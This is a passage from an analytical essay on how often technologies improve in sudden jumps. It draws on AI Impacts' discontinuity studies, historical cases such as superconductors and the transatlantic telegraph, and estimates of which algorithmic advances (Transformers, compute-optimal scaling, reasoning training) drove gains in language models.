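Patents provide some support for this. In 2015 Hyejin Youn and colleagues used the US Patent Office's codes for types of technology to study patents from 1790 to 2010. New codes became much rarer over time, but inventors kept combining existing ones in new ways at a steady rate. The codes are an imperfect guide, since officials create them for filing patents and may be slow to recognise something new. The evidence from scientific papers is more mixed. Li and colleagues found that a breakthrough and the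 paper it displaced were in the same field 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for random pairs. They take this as evidence that breakthroughs come from focused work rather than random recombination, although combining two ideas from the same field is also recombination.

If Arthur is right, every invention has several ingredients, though all except one may have existed already. His theory even gives some support to the single-ingredient claim, because one new component can make many inventions possible at once, as the transistor did. Twenty components can form 190 pairs and over a million sets of all sizes. A twenty-first adds twenty pairs and doubles the number of sets. Nearly all of these combinations will be useless, and somebody has to find the good ones. In a 2001 study of patents, Lee Fleming found that unfamiliar combinations were less useful on average than familiar ones, but that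 their usefulness varied more, with more failures and more breakthroughs.

Sometimes the parts exist and only the idea of combining them is missing. Potter, in another passage on (Roughly) Daily, gives the example of the maser, a forerunner of the laser that amplifies microwaves. He cites the historian Joan Bromberg, who found that the science and technology behind it had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them in 1951. Potter thinks such long waits are common, or at least might be. Of the cases here, this is about the closest to a small theoretical step that nobody had taken although everything was ready. But Townes had worked on radar during the war, and radar had greatly improved the equipment for producing and detecting microwaves. An earlier physicist with the same insight would have had much worse equipment for building a maser. Nikolay Basov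 and Alexander Prokhorov in Moscow also developed the idea independently within a few years of Townes.

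## How often technologies jump, and whether experts see it coming

Fission, powered flight and the maser are famous, so they are poor evidence of how often technologies jump. Estimating that requires measuring progress in many technologies, including some that improved smoothly. The most detailed attempt in the debate about AI is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, which kept adding cases until 2020.

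### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers first collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved suddenly. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google for pictures of abrupt graphs, and offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples, as Discover reported. They then needed a measure of progress with usable historical data for each technology, and there are usually several to choose from. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight for the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, including the pounds of cotton one worker can clean in a day and the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton.

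Next they worked out how fast the measure had been improving before each new record. They usually assumed either linear growth (the same amount each year) or exponential growth (the same percentage each year), depending on the shape of the earlier data. For linear growth, the size of a jump is

years gained = (new record − old record) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the old record

Suppose the old record is 600 units, the technology has been improving by 2 units a year, and five years later somebody reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would normally have taken 100 years but took five, so the size of the jump is 95 years. A technology that makes no progress for a century and then returns to its earlier trend all at once does not count as having jumped, because the years that passed are subtracted.

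AI Impacts records every jump of more than ten years and calls those of at least a hundred years large. A researcher then judges whether each jump is *robust*, meaning that it clearly departs from an established trend. Even a very large jump can fail this test if the earlier records are few or erratic. For example, cotton gins of 1747 and 1788 each count as a jump of more than a thousand years, but quite possibly only because so little is known about earlier gins.

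### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor is a material that loses all its electrical resistance below a certain temperature. In 1911 Dutch physicists found that mercury does this at 4.2 kelvins, or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. By 1986 the highest known temperature for superconductivity was 35 kelvins, an average rise of 0.41 kelvins a year. In 1987 it reached 93 kelvins. At the earlier rate, the extra 58 kelvins would have taken about 140 years, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts the discovery as a 140-year jump.

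Physicists made this discovery without guidance from theory. The accepted theory, published in 1957, appeared to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvins. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller at IBM's laboratory in Zurich nevertheless tried ceramics, which are usually poor conductors. According to Université Paris-Saclay, the French chemist Bernard Raveau had recently discovered the family of materials they used. One of these gave them the 1986 record. Paul Chu's group in Houston happened to have high-pressure equipment, so they squeezed the material. Chu told Time that known theories gave no reason to expect its superconducting temperature to rise rapidly, but it "shot up like a rocket". He and his colleagues in Alabama then imitated the effect of pressure by replacing lanthanum with yttrium, whose atoms are smaller, and reached 93 kelvins.

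Other physicists quickly saw the importance of the work. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize nineteen months after submitting their paper. *April 1986* (Garisto, 2023) calls this the shortest time ever between a discovery and a Nobel Prize in Physics. The new record passed 77 kelvins, the boiling point of nitrogen, so people could cool the material with cheap liquid nitrogen. But the ceramics are brittle and hard to make into wire, and practical uses took much longer to arrive.

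The figure of 140 years assumes linear growth. If growth was exponential instead, the record had been rising by about 2.9% a year, and the step from 35 to 93 kelvins equals only about 34 years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' choice is reasonable, because the earlier records do not clearly curve upward, but someone who assumed exponential growth would not call this jump large.

A jump also makes the next one count for fewer years. The 1986 record was about 12 kelvins above the one before it, and AI Impacts counts it as a jump of 26 years. Later in 1987 another ceramic raised the record by 12 kelvins, from 93 to 105. AI Impacts counts this as only ten years, probably because the average rate of increase since 1911 had almost tripled by then.

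### The ten largest cases

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises the results for 37 trends. Ten events produced robust jumps equal to more than a century of progress. Another five produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years: the British warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 jet aircraft in 1956, metal pellets that scientists shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper.

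The table lists the ten large events. The classification in the last column is ours, not AI Impacts'. "New use" means people extended an existing technology to a task it could not do before.

| Event | Measure | Years gained | Mainly due to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 | Greater size |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | Greater size |
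| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | New use |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | New use |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | Greater size |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | New use |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 | Greater size |
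| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 | Theoretical advance |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | New use |
| Yttrium ceramic, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | New material |

Only one of the ten events, the atomic bomb, can be attributed mainly to a theoretical advance, and even that is generous because the bomb also owed much to experiment and industry. Theory did play a part in some of the others. Othmar Ammann, who designed the George Washington Bridge, made its deck much thinner than usual by relying on a theory that the weight of a long deck helps to hold it steady. Josef Melan had published the basis of this theory in 1888. But the bridge's span was nearly twice as long as any before it, so Ammann also needed a river crossing that justified that length and a city that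 could pay for it. No small theoretical advance produced any of the ten jumps on its own.

This counts against the claim that such things happen often, though only weakly, because AI Impacts, like Hindsight and TRACES, worked backwards from results. Grace also glanced at a list of scientific discoveries and thought about seventy from the twentieth century were on the level of fission and the new superconductors. If only those two caused jumps, the share is about 3%. It could be higher, since nobody has checked most of the seventy, but penicillin is on the list and AI Impacts could not find a jump that it caused.

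AI Impacts' main project page gives larger totals of 88 jumps, 39 of them large. These totals include jumps that aren't robust, and they count an event once for every measure on which it broke the trend. The Pyramid of Djoser broke the trend on three measures of height, the *Great Eastern* on two measures of ship size, and the 1919 flight for both passengers and weapons, so the ten events account for 14 large robust jumps. The five smaller events add six more, because HMS *Warrior* counts twice. The other 68 jumps belong to trends that were too unclear for a firm judgement, which leaves 20 robust jumps in total. Counted by event, the total is 63, including 48 events that produced no robust jump. The project page and Grace's summary at the end of her article both give 38 trends instead of 37.

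Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contain at least one large robust jump. On average, a trend has about a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year, and these jumps account for about 14% of all the progress that AI Impacts measured.

Of the 88 jumps, 73 are in 16 measures of what AI Impacts calls product "features", qualities such as a ship's size that were not the technology's main purpose. Six other measures are closer to what a product is for, and they contain only two jumps, neither of them large. Features may jump more often because a builder with enough money can greatly increase one without making the product more useful. The *Great Eastern* seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun shot about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything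 smaller than a city, and the Germans used it mainly to frighten Parisians.

Several famous inventions did not produce a robust jump. Telecommunications capacity and particle accelerator energy both rose smoothly. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made neural networks popular in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the trend, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of data to compare it with.

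### A count that did not start from suspicious cases

AI Impacts' researchers went looking for jumps, so 32% is probably too high for technologies in general. They describe their results as a loose upper bound, though they examined only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had no obvious reason to favour sudden progress. For most of them, he read the Wikipedia article and made a quick judgement. He judged that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the technologies), including those in aviation, printing, radar and aluminium. He supposed that about a third of these would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large robust jump, which would be 4 of the 50 technologies,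 or 8%.

Sempere thinks this standard is too strict because it excludes jumps that probably happened but are poorly recorded. He is also surprised that AI Impacts does not count the fall in book prices after the invention of the printing press. Grace explains that prices had already fallen about as much when paper replaced parchment.

A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the estimate might instead be too high, because some of the 50 entries are broad fields that contain many technologies. Suppose a field contains twenty technologies, each with a 2% chance of jumping. The chance that at least one jumps is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, so the field looks far more prone to jumps than the technologies in it. Sempere checked this by dividing his list into broad and narrow entries, and found big jumps in 24% of each group. Fifty entries are too few to be sure, but the result suggests that breadth was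 not the main problem.

Individual entries are easier to dispute. Sempere counts the transistor because of the MOSFET, a type invented in 1959 that engineers could eventually make much smaller than earlier transistors. But the first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than their rivals, and the number of computations a dollar could buy kept growing at almost the same rate. Another critic doubted whether petroleum belongs on the list, since a jump in petroleum use doesn't imply a jump in people's ability to heat a house.

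Sempere also commented on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, in which Yudkowsky, Christiano and others repeatedly mentioned a 5% chance of a jump, and said that his own base rate was much higher. However, the 5% was for a jump at one particular point in a technology's development, while his 24% covers its entire history. He estimates that in technologies that did jump, the jump came an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later.

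His comment gives several examples of what he calls "cheap physics hacks", simple tricks that greatly improved an industrial process. One is the modern way of making aluminium. In 1886 Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could dissolve aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and separate the metal with an electric current. Aluminium had been a luxury and soon became a cheap industrial material. This is a better example of a small advance with a large and rapid effect than anything on AI Impacts' list. But it was an experimental discovery, and it depended on generators that had only recently made large currents affordable.

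### Which measures matter

Almost any technology can look smooth or sudden, depending on the measure. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. One of the first atomic bombs was about 4,500 times as powerful as its weight in TNT. AI Impacts assumes exponential growth and calculates that this jump equaled roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Assuming linear growth instead, the same rounded figures would give about three million years. Measured by cost, there may have been no jump, although the evidence is weak. Weight matters to a general who wants one aircraft to be able to destroy a city, while an official paying for the whole arsenal may care more about cost.

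The *Great Eastern* shows how much the assumed curve can affect how early a technology appears to be. The size of British warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. If ships in general followed that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, not 400. But the curve was bound to fail soon, because ships can't be infinitely large.

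How the first telegraph cable's speed compares with a ship's depends on the length of the message. The cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, or about six words an hour. A fast steamship took roughly nine days, so the ship was quicker for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts measured the speed for a 140-character message.

Another problem is that AI Impacts needs at least two earlier records to calculate a trend, so it can't measure a jump from nothing, such as the first powered flight. This leaves out some of the cases people find most worrying. Sempere's list does include such cases, among them aviation, spaceflight and PCR, a method of copying DNA that had no close predecessor. However, whether a technology starts from nothing also depends on the measure. If the measure is how far a person can travel through the air, the Wright brothers were well behind the balloonists.

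Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how to choose. Christiano argues that where people spend a lot of money and the results matter, progress is gradual on most measures. In his view the Wrights' first aeroplane is no exception, because it had to become much better before it was important, which is why few people were working on flight. He thinks that by the time a technology has a large effect on the world, there is an industry behind it and a trend to extrapolate.

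Yudkowsky thinks such trends can be smooth and still not help anyone predict what is coming. When Christiano asked him why an AI would make almost no progress and then suddenly a great deal, he compared the question to asking for predictions about global warming at the time of *Homo erectus*. Human ancestors may have been gradually getting smarter then, but they had no measurable effect on the climate, so a graph of the climate would not have helped predict global warming.

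One critic asked whether progress in shipbuilding looked continuous to the Aztecs, who had no warning that the Spanish were coming, however smooth the trend in Europe had been. Another argued that researchers who can choose a measure after the event will always find a smooth one, so the claim that progress is smooth explains nothing.

Researchers could avoid this last objection by choosing the measure in advance and using whatever people were already paying to improve. AI Impacts' results partly support Christiano, since the jumps are concentrated in features such as size, and the closest measures of overall value show none. But there were only three such measures, and data for them was among the hardest to find. The rule also doesn't work when nobody yet knows what is valuable. In 1935, for example, industry was paying for better explosives but not for energy from uranium.

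### Sudden but foreseeable, and the reverse

The atomic bomb was not the only large jump that experts could have foreseen. An intercontinental ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, and this sets a minimum speed for crossing an ocean. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees covers ground at a speed of

√(g × R ÷ 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the distance. The shortest Atlantic crossing is about 1,600 miles, which gives roughly 7,000 knots. Aircraft of the time crossed at a few hundred knots. Any missile that could reach the other side therefore had to beat them by a huge margin, and Grace points out that someone who watched the range of rockets grow could have predicted the jump years ahead.

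Something similar happened with the 1919 flight. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but none could stay in the air long enough to cross the ocean, so their speed had no effect on the record. When their range reached 1,600 miles, all those years of improvement showed up in the record at once. Several teams were competing for a newspaper's prize, so probably few people in aviation were astonished that one of them succeeded. The superconductors of 1987 are different, because the leading theory had seemed to rule them out.

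Experts can also be surprised when there is no jump. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) describes how penicillin was neglected for about ten years after its discovery, largely because experts doubted or misunderstood its properties. Alexander Fleming, who discovered it, thought it was suitable only for infections on the surface of the body. Penicillin could cure syphilis, yet deaths from the disease in the United States show no jump of even ten years' progress. An earlier drug had already made syphilis much easier to treat, and the steepest fall in deaths began slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely.

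Korzekwa, who worked on AI Impacts' investigation, noticed several patterns in the technologies he studied. The first version of a new technology is usually almost useless. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing in Ireland. Progress then tends to speed up. The brightness of the most intense artificial light doubled every ten years before 1945, but about every six months for more than fifteen years after the laser was invented in 1960. Less famous advances often come shortly before the famous one, as bright explosive flashes in the 1940s came before the laser.

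If the first pattern holds, people usually get some warning even when a technology starts from nothing, because its first versions are useless. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. Korzekwa attributes this to the Manhattan Project having to produce a usable weapon quickly from very scarce materials, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything.

The fourth pattern is that, in nearly every major advance Korzekwa examined closely, experts disagreed about what would work until somebody made it work. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed. Manhattan Project scientists had widely different estimates of how powerful the first bomb would be, and some expected it to fail completely.

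Theory mattered for the first transatlantic telegraph cable. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had calculated that the delay in a signal would grow with the square of the cable's length. The company's electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, rejected this and tried to force signals through with about 2,000 volts, which probably hastened the cable's failure after a few weeks. For the second cable, engineers used a thicker conductor and Thomson's very sensitive receiver.

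These disagreements were narrower than they may sound. The experts on the bomb, the laser and the cable were all trying to build the thing that eventually worked, so they found it at least conceivable. Korzekwa says that such communities "mostly knew what they didn't know". For example, doctors argued about whether penicillin was stable enough to be useful, but agreed that the mould made a substance that kills bacteria. Flight may be an exception, because some experts were still arguing about how birds soar when the Wrights flew. When a commenter raised this, Korzekwa accepted that it might count against his view.

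Korzekwa has not tested any of the patterns statistically, and he puts the chance that at least one is mostly wrong at about 50%. Most of his cases began as candidates for AI Impacts' investigation, so his sample is skewed towards technologies with a clear first version and a measurable result. One commenter objected that computers, guns and mobile phones developed more gradually and might not fit, and Korzekwa basically agreed. He also left out record-breaking ships and buildings, where nobody had learned to do anything new, so the patterns may not hold for technologies that improve mainly by getting bigger.

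Another problem with using expert disagreement as a warning sign is that experts also disagree about things that never work, and Korzekwa looked only at advances that succeeded. In 1989, two researchers in Utah wrongly claimed to have achieved nuclear fusion in a jar of water, and chemists and physicists argued for months about whether they had.

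## Which advances produced the gains in language models

Researchers can measure how much one invention contributes to a modern language model by removing it, retraining the model and seeing how much worse it gets. They can also train designs from ten years ago on today's computers. This makes language models easier to study than the aeroplane, because nobody can rerun its development to see what difference the wind tunnel made.

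In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that better algorithms gave language models a compute-equivalent gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. They fitted curves to data from hundreds of published models, a method that doesn't show which inventions were responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to try to identify them in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The figures below are from that paper's 2026 revision.

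### Removing one part at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern model of 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one part at a time for an older or simpler version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

| Part | What it does | Gain from the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Sets how each unit responds to its input | 1.17× |
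| Position encoding | Represents the order of the words | 1.44× |
| Normalisation before each layer, not after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how large the adjustments are at each stage of training | under 1.05× |
| Optimiser | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67× |

None of these changes reached 2×, and their combined effect was smaller than their separate effects implied. When the researchers replaced four parts at once to imitate a 2017 model, the loss was 1.33×, compared with the 3.55× implied by the separate results. For the whole path from the older LSTM design to the modern model, the measured gain was 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

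Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The modern car might run far worse than a real Model T, because the rest of it was built for a different engine. Removing parts one by one therefore gives each too much credit, as it did for the five factors whose shares added to 444%.

Some advances are hard to test in such small models, so the researchers took estimates for them from other studies. These were about 2× for mixture of experts (running only part of the network for each word), 3× for better training data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into pieces. These bring the total to about 76×, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

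### From LSTMs to Transformers

Most of the missing gain seems to come from the change of network design in 2017. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), in 1997. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. After each token it updates the memory by a rule of the form

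new memory = f × old memory + i × new content

The network calculates f and i, two numbers between 0 and 1, from what it has just read. If f is 1 and i is 0, the memory stays as it was. If f is 0, the old content disappears.

This has two drawbacks. Information from the first token of a passage has to survive 99 updates to be useful at the hundredth token. And the computer can't process the fiftieth token until it has finished the forty-ninth, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once is mostly idle.

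A Transformer replaces this memory with *attention*, which connects each token directly to all the earlier ones. For every token the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. Suppose that "it" scores 2 against "letter" and 0 against two other words. The weights are proportional to e², e⁰ and e⁰, or about 7.4, 1 and 1, so "letter" gets 79% of the weight. If "letter" were a hundred words further back and the scores were the same, its weight would be too. During training the computer can also process all the tokens of a passage at once.

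Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a step-by-step translation network in 2014. The Google researchers who designed the Transformer in 2017 kept attention and removed the step-by-step processing. That is a fairly small change to describe, but its benefit was clear from the first paper, in which a basic Transformer beat Google's LSTM-based translation system with about a seventh of the training compute. The design also depended on graphics processors, which can do many calculations in parallel.

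Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level, which takes a larger model. They estimate that it would have needed about 77 times as much at the compute budgets of 2017. By contrast, the modern Transformer and the imitation of the 2017 one improved at nearly the same rate as they grew, so the refinements made since 2017 seem to reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at any size.

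### Smaller models and more text

The other advance that mattered much more at large scale was a rule for dividing training compute between model size and amount of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any extra compute to make models larger. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times for the same increase in compute. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Both used about the same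 amount of compute, but Chinchilla was trained on about five times as much text.

Kaplan's rule was wrong partly because his team fitted it to small models and didn't count all the parameters. It gives similar results to the corrected rule at the sizes the team tested, but the difference grows at larger compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction produced a 3.7× gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations, the budget they use for 2023. This assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's rule, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they had.

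### How much two advances explain

At the 2023 budget, the move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for an estimated 352× gain, the rebalancing for 3.7× and everything else for 2.6×, which multiply to about 3,360×. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so each share of the total doesn't depend on the order in which the advances arrived. On this logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain and the rebalancing for 16%, or 88% together.

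However, the 88% is a share of the 3,360× gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The two advances account for about 72% of the original 22,000×, which is 6.5 times larger.

The result also depends on a very long extrapolation. Every model in the scaling experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. By the six-operations rule, the largest Transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 compute budget is about 65,000 times larger. If the difference between the two designs' rates of improvement is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total could range from 485× to 35,860×. With another way of extending the curves, it ranges from 17× to over two million. The two advances supply most of the gain in all these versions, so that conclusion is more reliable than any of the totals.

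The choice of LSTM is another weak point. The LSTM had a single layer, worked on passages of 128 tokens and left out later improvements to the design. The researchers also tried a two-layer version, which did worse. But developers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did for a simple optimiser that researchers had long thought unsuitable for Transformers. On the other hand, counting operations leaves out the Transformer's advantage on parallel hardware, and longer passages would probably have favoured the Transformer too.

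### Why an advance can look minor at first

The Transformer and the rebalancing are *scale-dependent* advances, meaning their compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute. Such an advance can look worthless in its first test, as a short derivation shows.

A language model's error can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Experiments suggest that the part of the error above this floor falls as a power of compute. Suppose it is aC^(−α) for the old method and bC^(−β) for the new one, where C is training compute and β is larger than α. If the new method reaches the same error with G times less compute, then

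aC^(−α) = b(C/G)^(−β)

and solving for G gives

G = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

The first factor is constant, so the gain grows as C^(1 − α/β). If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale.

For illustration, let α/β be 0.7 and let the two methods be equally good at 10¹⁶ operations. (The measured exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, a ratio of 0.72.)

| Compute used by the old method | Compute-equivalent gain |
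|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1× |
| 10¹⁸ | 4× |
| 10²⁰ | 16× |
| 10²² | 63× |
| 10²⁴ | about 250× |

A researcher who tested the new method only at 10¹⁶ operations would see no benefit. If the curves crossed at 10¹⁸ instead, then in the small test the new method would need four times as much compute as the old one, and the researcher would probably abandon it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such methods may exist.

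The size of the gain also depends on which method's compute we hold fixed. If C is the *new* method's compute, the gain grows as C^(β/α − 1), and in the same example it is about 2,700× at C = 10²⁴. The 2023 totals above appear to be calculated this way.

The gain in this model rises smoothly, and someone who tests both methods at several sizes can see the curves separate. But Kaplan and colleagues tested many sizes and still drew the wrong conclusion about larger ones.

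Scale-dependent advances also make it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving. Suppose developers adopted the Transformer and mixture of experts, then invented nothing more and only trained larger models every year. Their efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but would stay at 2× relative to ordinary Transformers, which means no progress. Growing budgets can therefore make a single invention look like a steady stream of inventions.

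### Rival estimates

Other estimates differ widely, partly because of this. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that the 22,000× estimate could be about ten times too high, because compute and measured efficiency tend to rise together in the historical data. A correction of that size would bring it close to Gundlach's total. For image recognition, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found a gain of 44× between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7× a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate about 2.1× a year for language models, but only about 20× in total for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations.

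Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at a much faster rate. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which a model scores about 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, since models of one generation share nearly the same recipe. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

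The estimate is very sensitive to k, because if compute does less to raise capability, the algorithms must have done more. One LLaMA generation implies a gain of 4× a year and another implies 20×, while the full range is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues also assume that the gain doesn't depend on scale, and say they don't have enough data to test this. Their estimate doesn't strictly conflict with Gundlach's, because Gundlach's stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning training.

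The name "algorithmic progress" is also disputed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may have come from better data, and warns that different assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compare changes in models between 2019 and 2025 with changes in open collections of training text. The early collection had about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later ones draw on scrapes of the whole internet and use trained filters to choose text that improves a model. Patel and Han say that a naive reading of their result would credit data with most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 and make the work on models look much less important.

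This result is compatible with Gundlach's conclusion, although the two seem opposed. The comparison behind it starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it excludes the largest architectural advance. Gundlach's experiments also found little benefit from later changes to the network itself. On both accounts, the many refinements published after 2017 mattered less than one would expect from their number.

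### Reasoning training

Reasoning training is the most recent candidate for a simple idea with a large effect. OpenAI released the first models that used it, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published its method.

The model gets a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question. It writes out its working and then an answer, and the program checks only the answer. Training then makes the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed ones less likely, without requiring examples of good working.

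DeepSeek's version compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model gets four of 16 attempts right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training then makes right attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences after adjusting for how spread out the scores are. Over many rounds of training, DeepSeek's model began to write much longer working and to go back and check its steps.

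The published improvements are large. OpenAI reported that on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. DeepSeek's comparison better isolates the effect of the training because it shows the same model before and after. R1-Zero, an experimental version given only this kind of extra training, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same contest.

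The contest results probably overstate the method's benefit, since the contest problems are so similar to the training problems. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. This length rises only from about 18 minutes for DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built, to 27 minutes for R1, according to data reproduced in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. But Epoch's estimates imply that the extra training used only about 18% as much compute as V3 had needed. Ho and a colleague at Epoch estimated that moving to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in ordinary training compute, though the models cost more to run because they generate so much text.

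The method works only on a model that already succeeds some of the time. If all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. DeepSeek reported that it first tried smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and saw no meaningful improvement on the contest. The method also needed large sets of problems with checkable answers and enough hardware to generate many long attempts.

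The idea was older. Ronald Williams had published a basic form of the training rule in 1992. In 2022 Google researchers showed that large models solve more problems when prompted to write out their steps, and Eric Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on the reasoning it had written when it reached correct answers. DeepSeek's case still fits the single-ingredient claim fairly well, because V3 was finished and R1 followed within a month. But in the field as a whole, models good enough to use the idea seem to have arrived after the idea did.

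### How large the step was

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, can measure the size of the step. Epoch sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score was 130.0 from 20 June 2024 until 12 September, when o1-mini scored 136.6, a gain of 6.6 points in 12 weeks.

Measured in years of earlier progress, as AI Impacts does, the size of the step depends on which earlier trend we choose.

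| Earlier trend | Points a year | Size of the step |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the record of June 2024 | 3.0 | 2.0 years |
| Line through the leading non-reasoning models, 2023 to 2025 | 6.4 | 0.8 years |
| Line through the leading models before April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.6 years |

The step therefore equaled roughly half a year to two years of earlier progress, far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. Accounting for the uncertainty in o1-mini's score (90% interval 133.0 to 138.0) widens the range to between about six weeks and two and a half years. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, passed o1-mini's score in February 2025, five and a half months after that model's release, so this check gives a result near the low end.

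The acceleration also may not have begun with o1. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores. In the best fit, the lines met at 8 April 2024, five months before the release of o1-mini, and the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Ho and colleagues also found a bend in April 2024. If the date is right, something other than o1 must have started the acceleration.

But two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump. If the scores jumped in September, the best-fitting bend would tend to come earlier, so that the second line could cover the rise. The 90% interval for the bend is also wide, from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. This gave the best predictions across three of its four measures, and showed a one-off jump followed by progress two to three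 times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures.

Epoch AI estimates, from data up to September 2026, that reasoning models gain 14 points a year and other models gain 6. Within a year, that 8-point difference adds more than the original 6.6-point jump. The faster rate therefore mattered more than the jump, and a method that detects only jumps would miss most of the effect.

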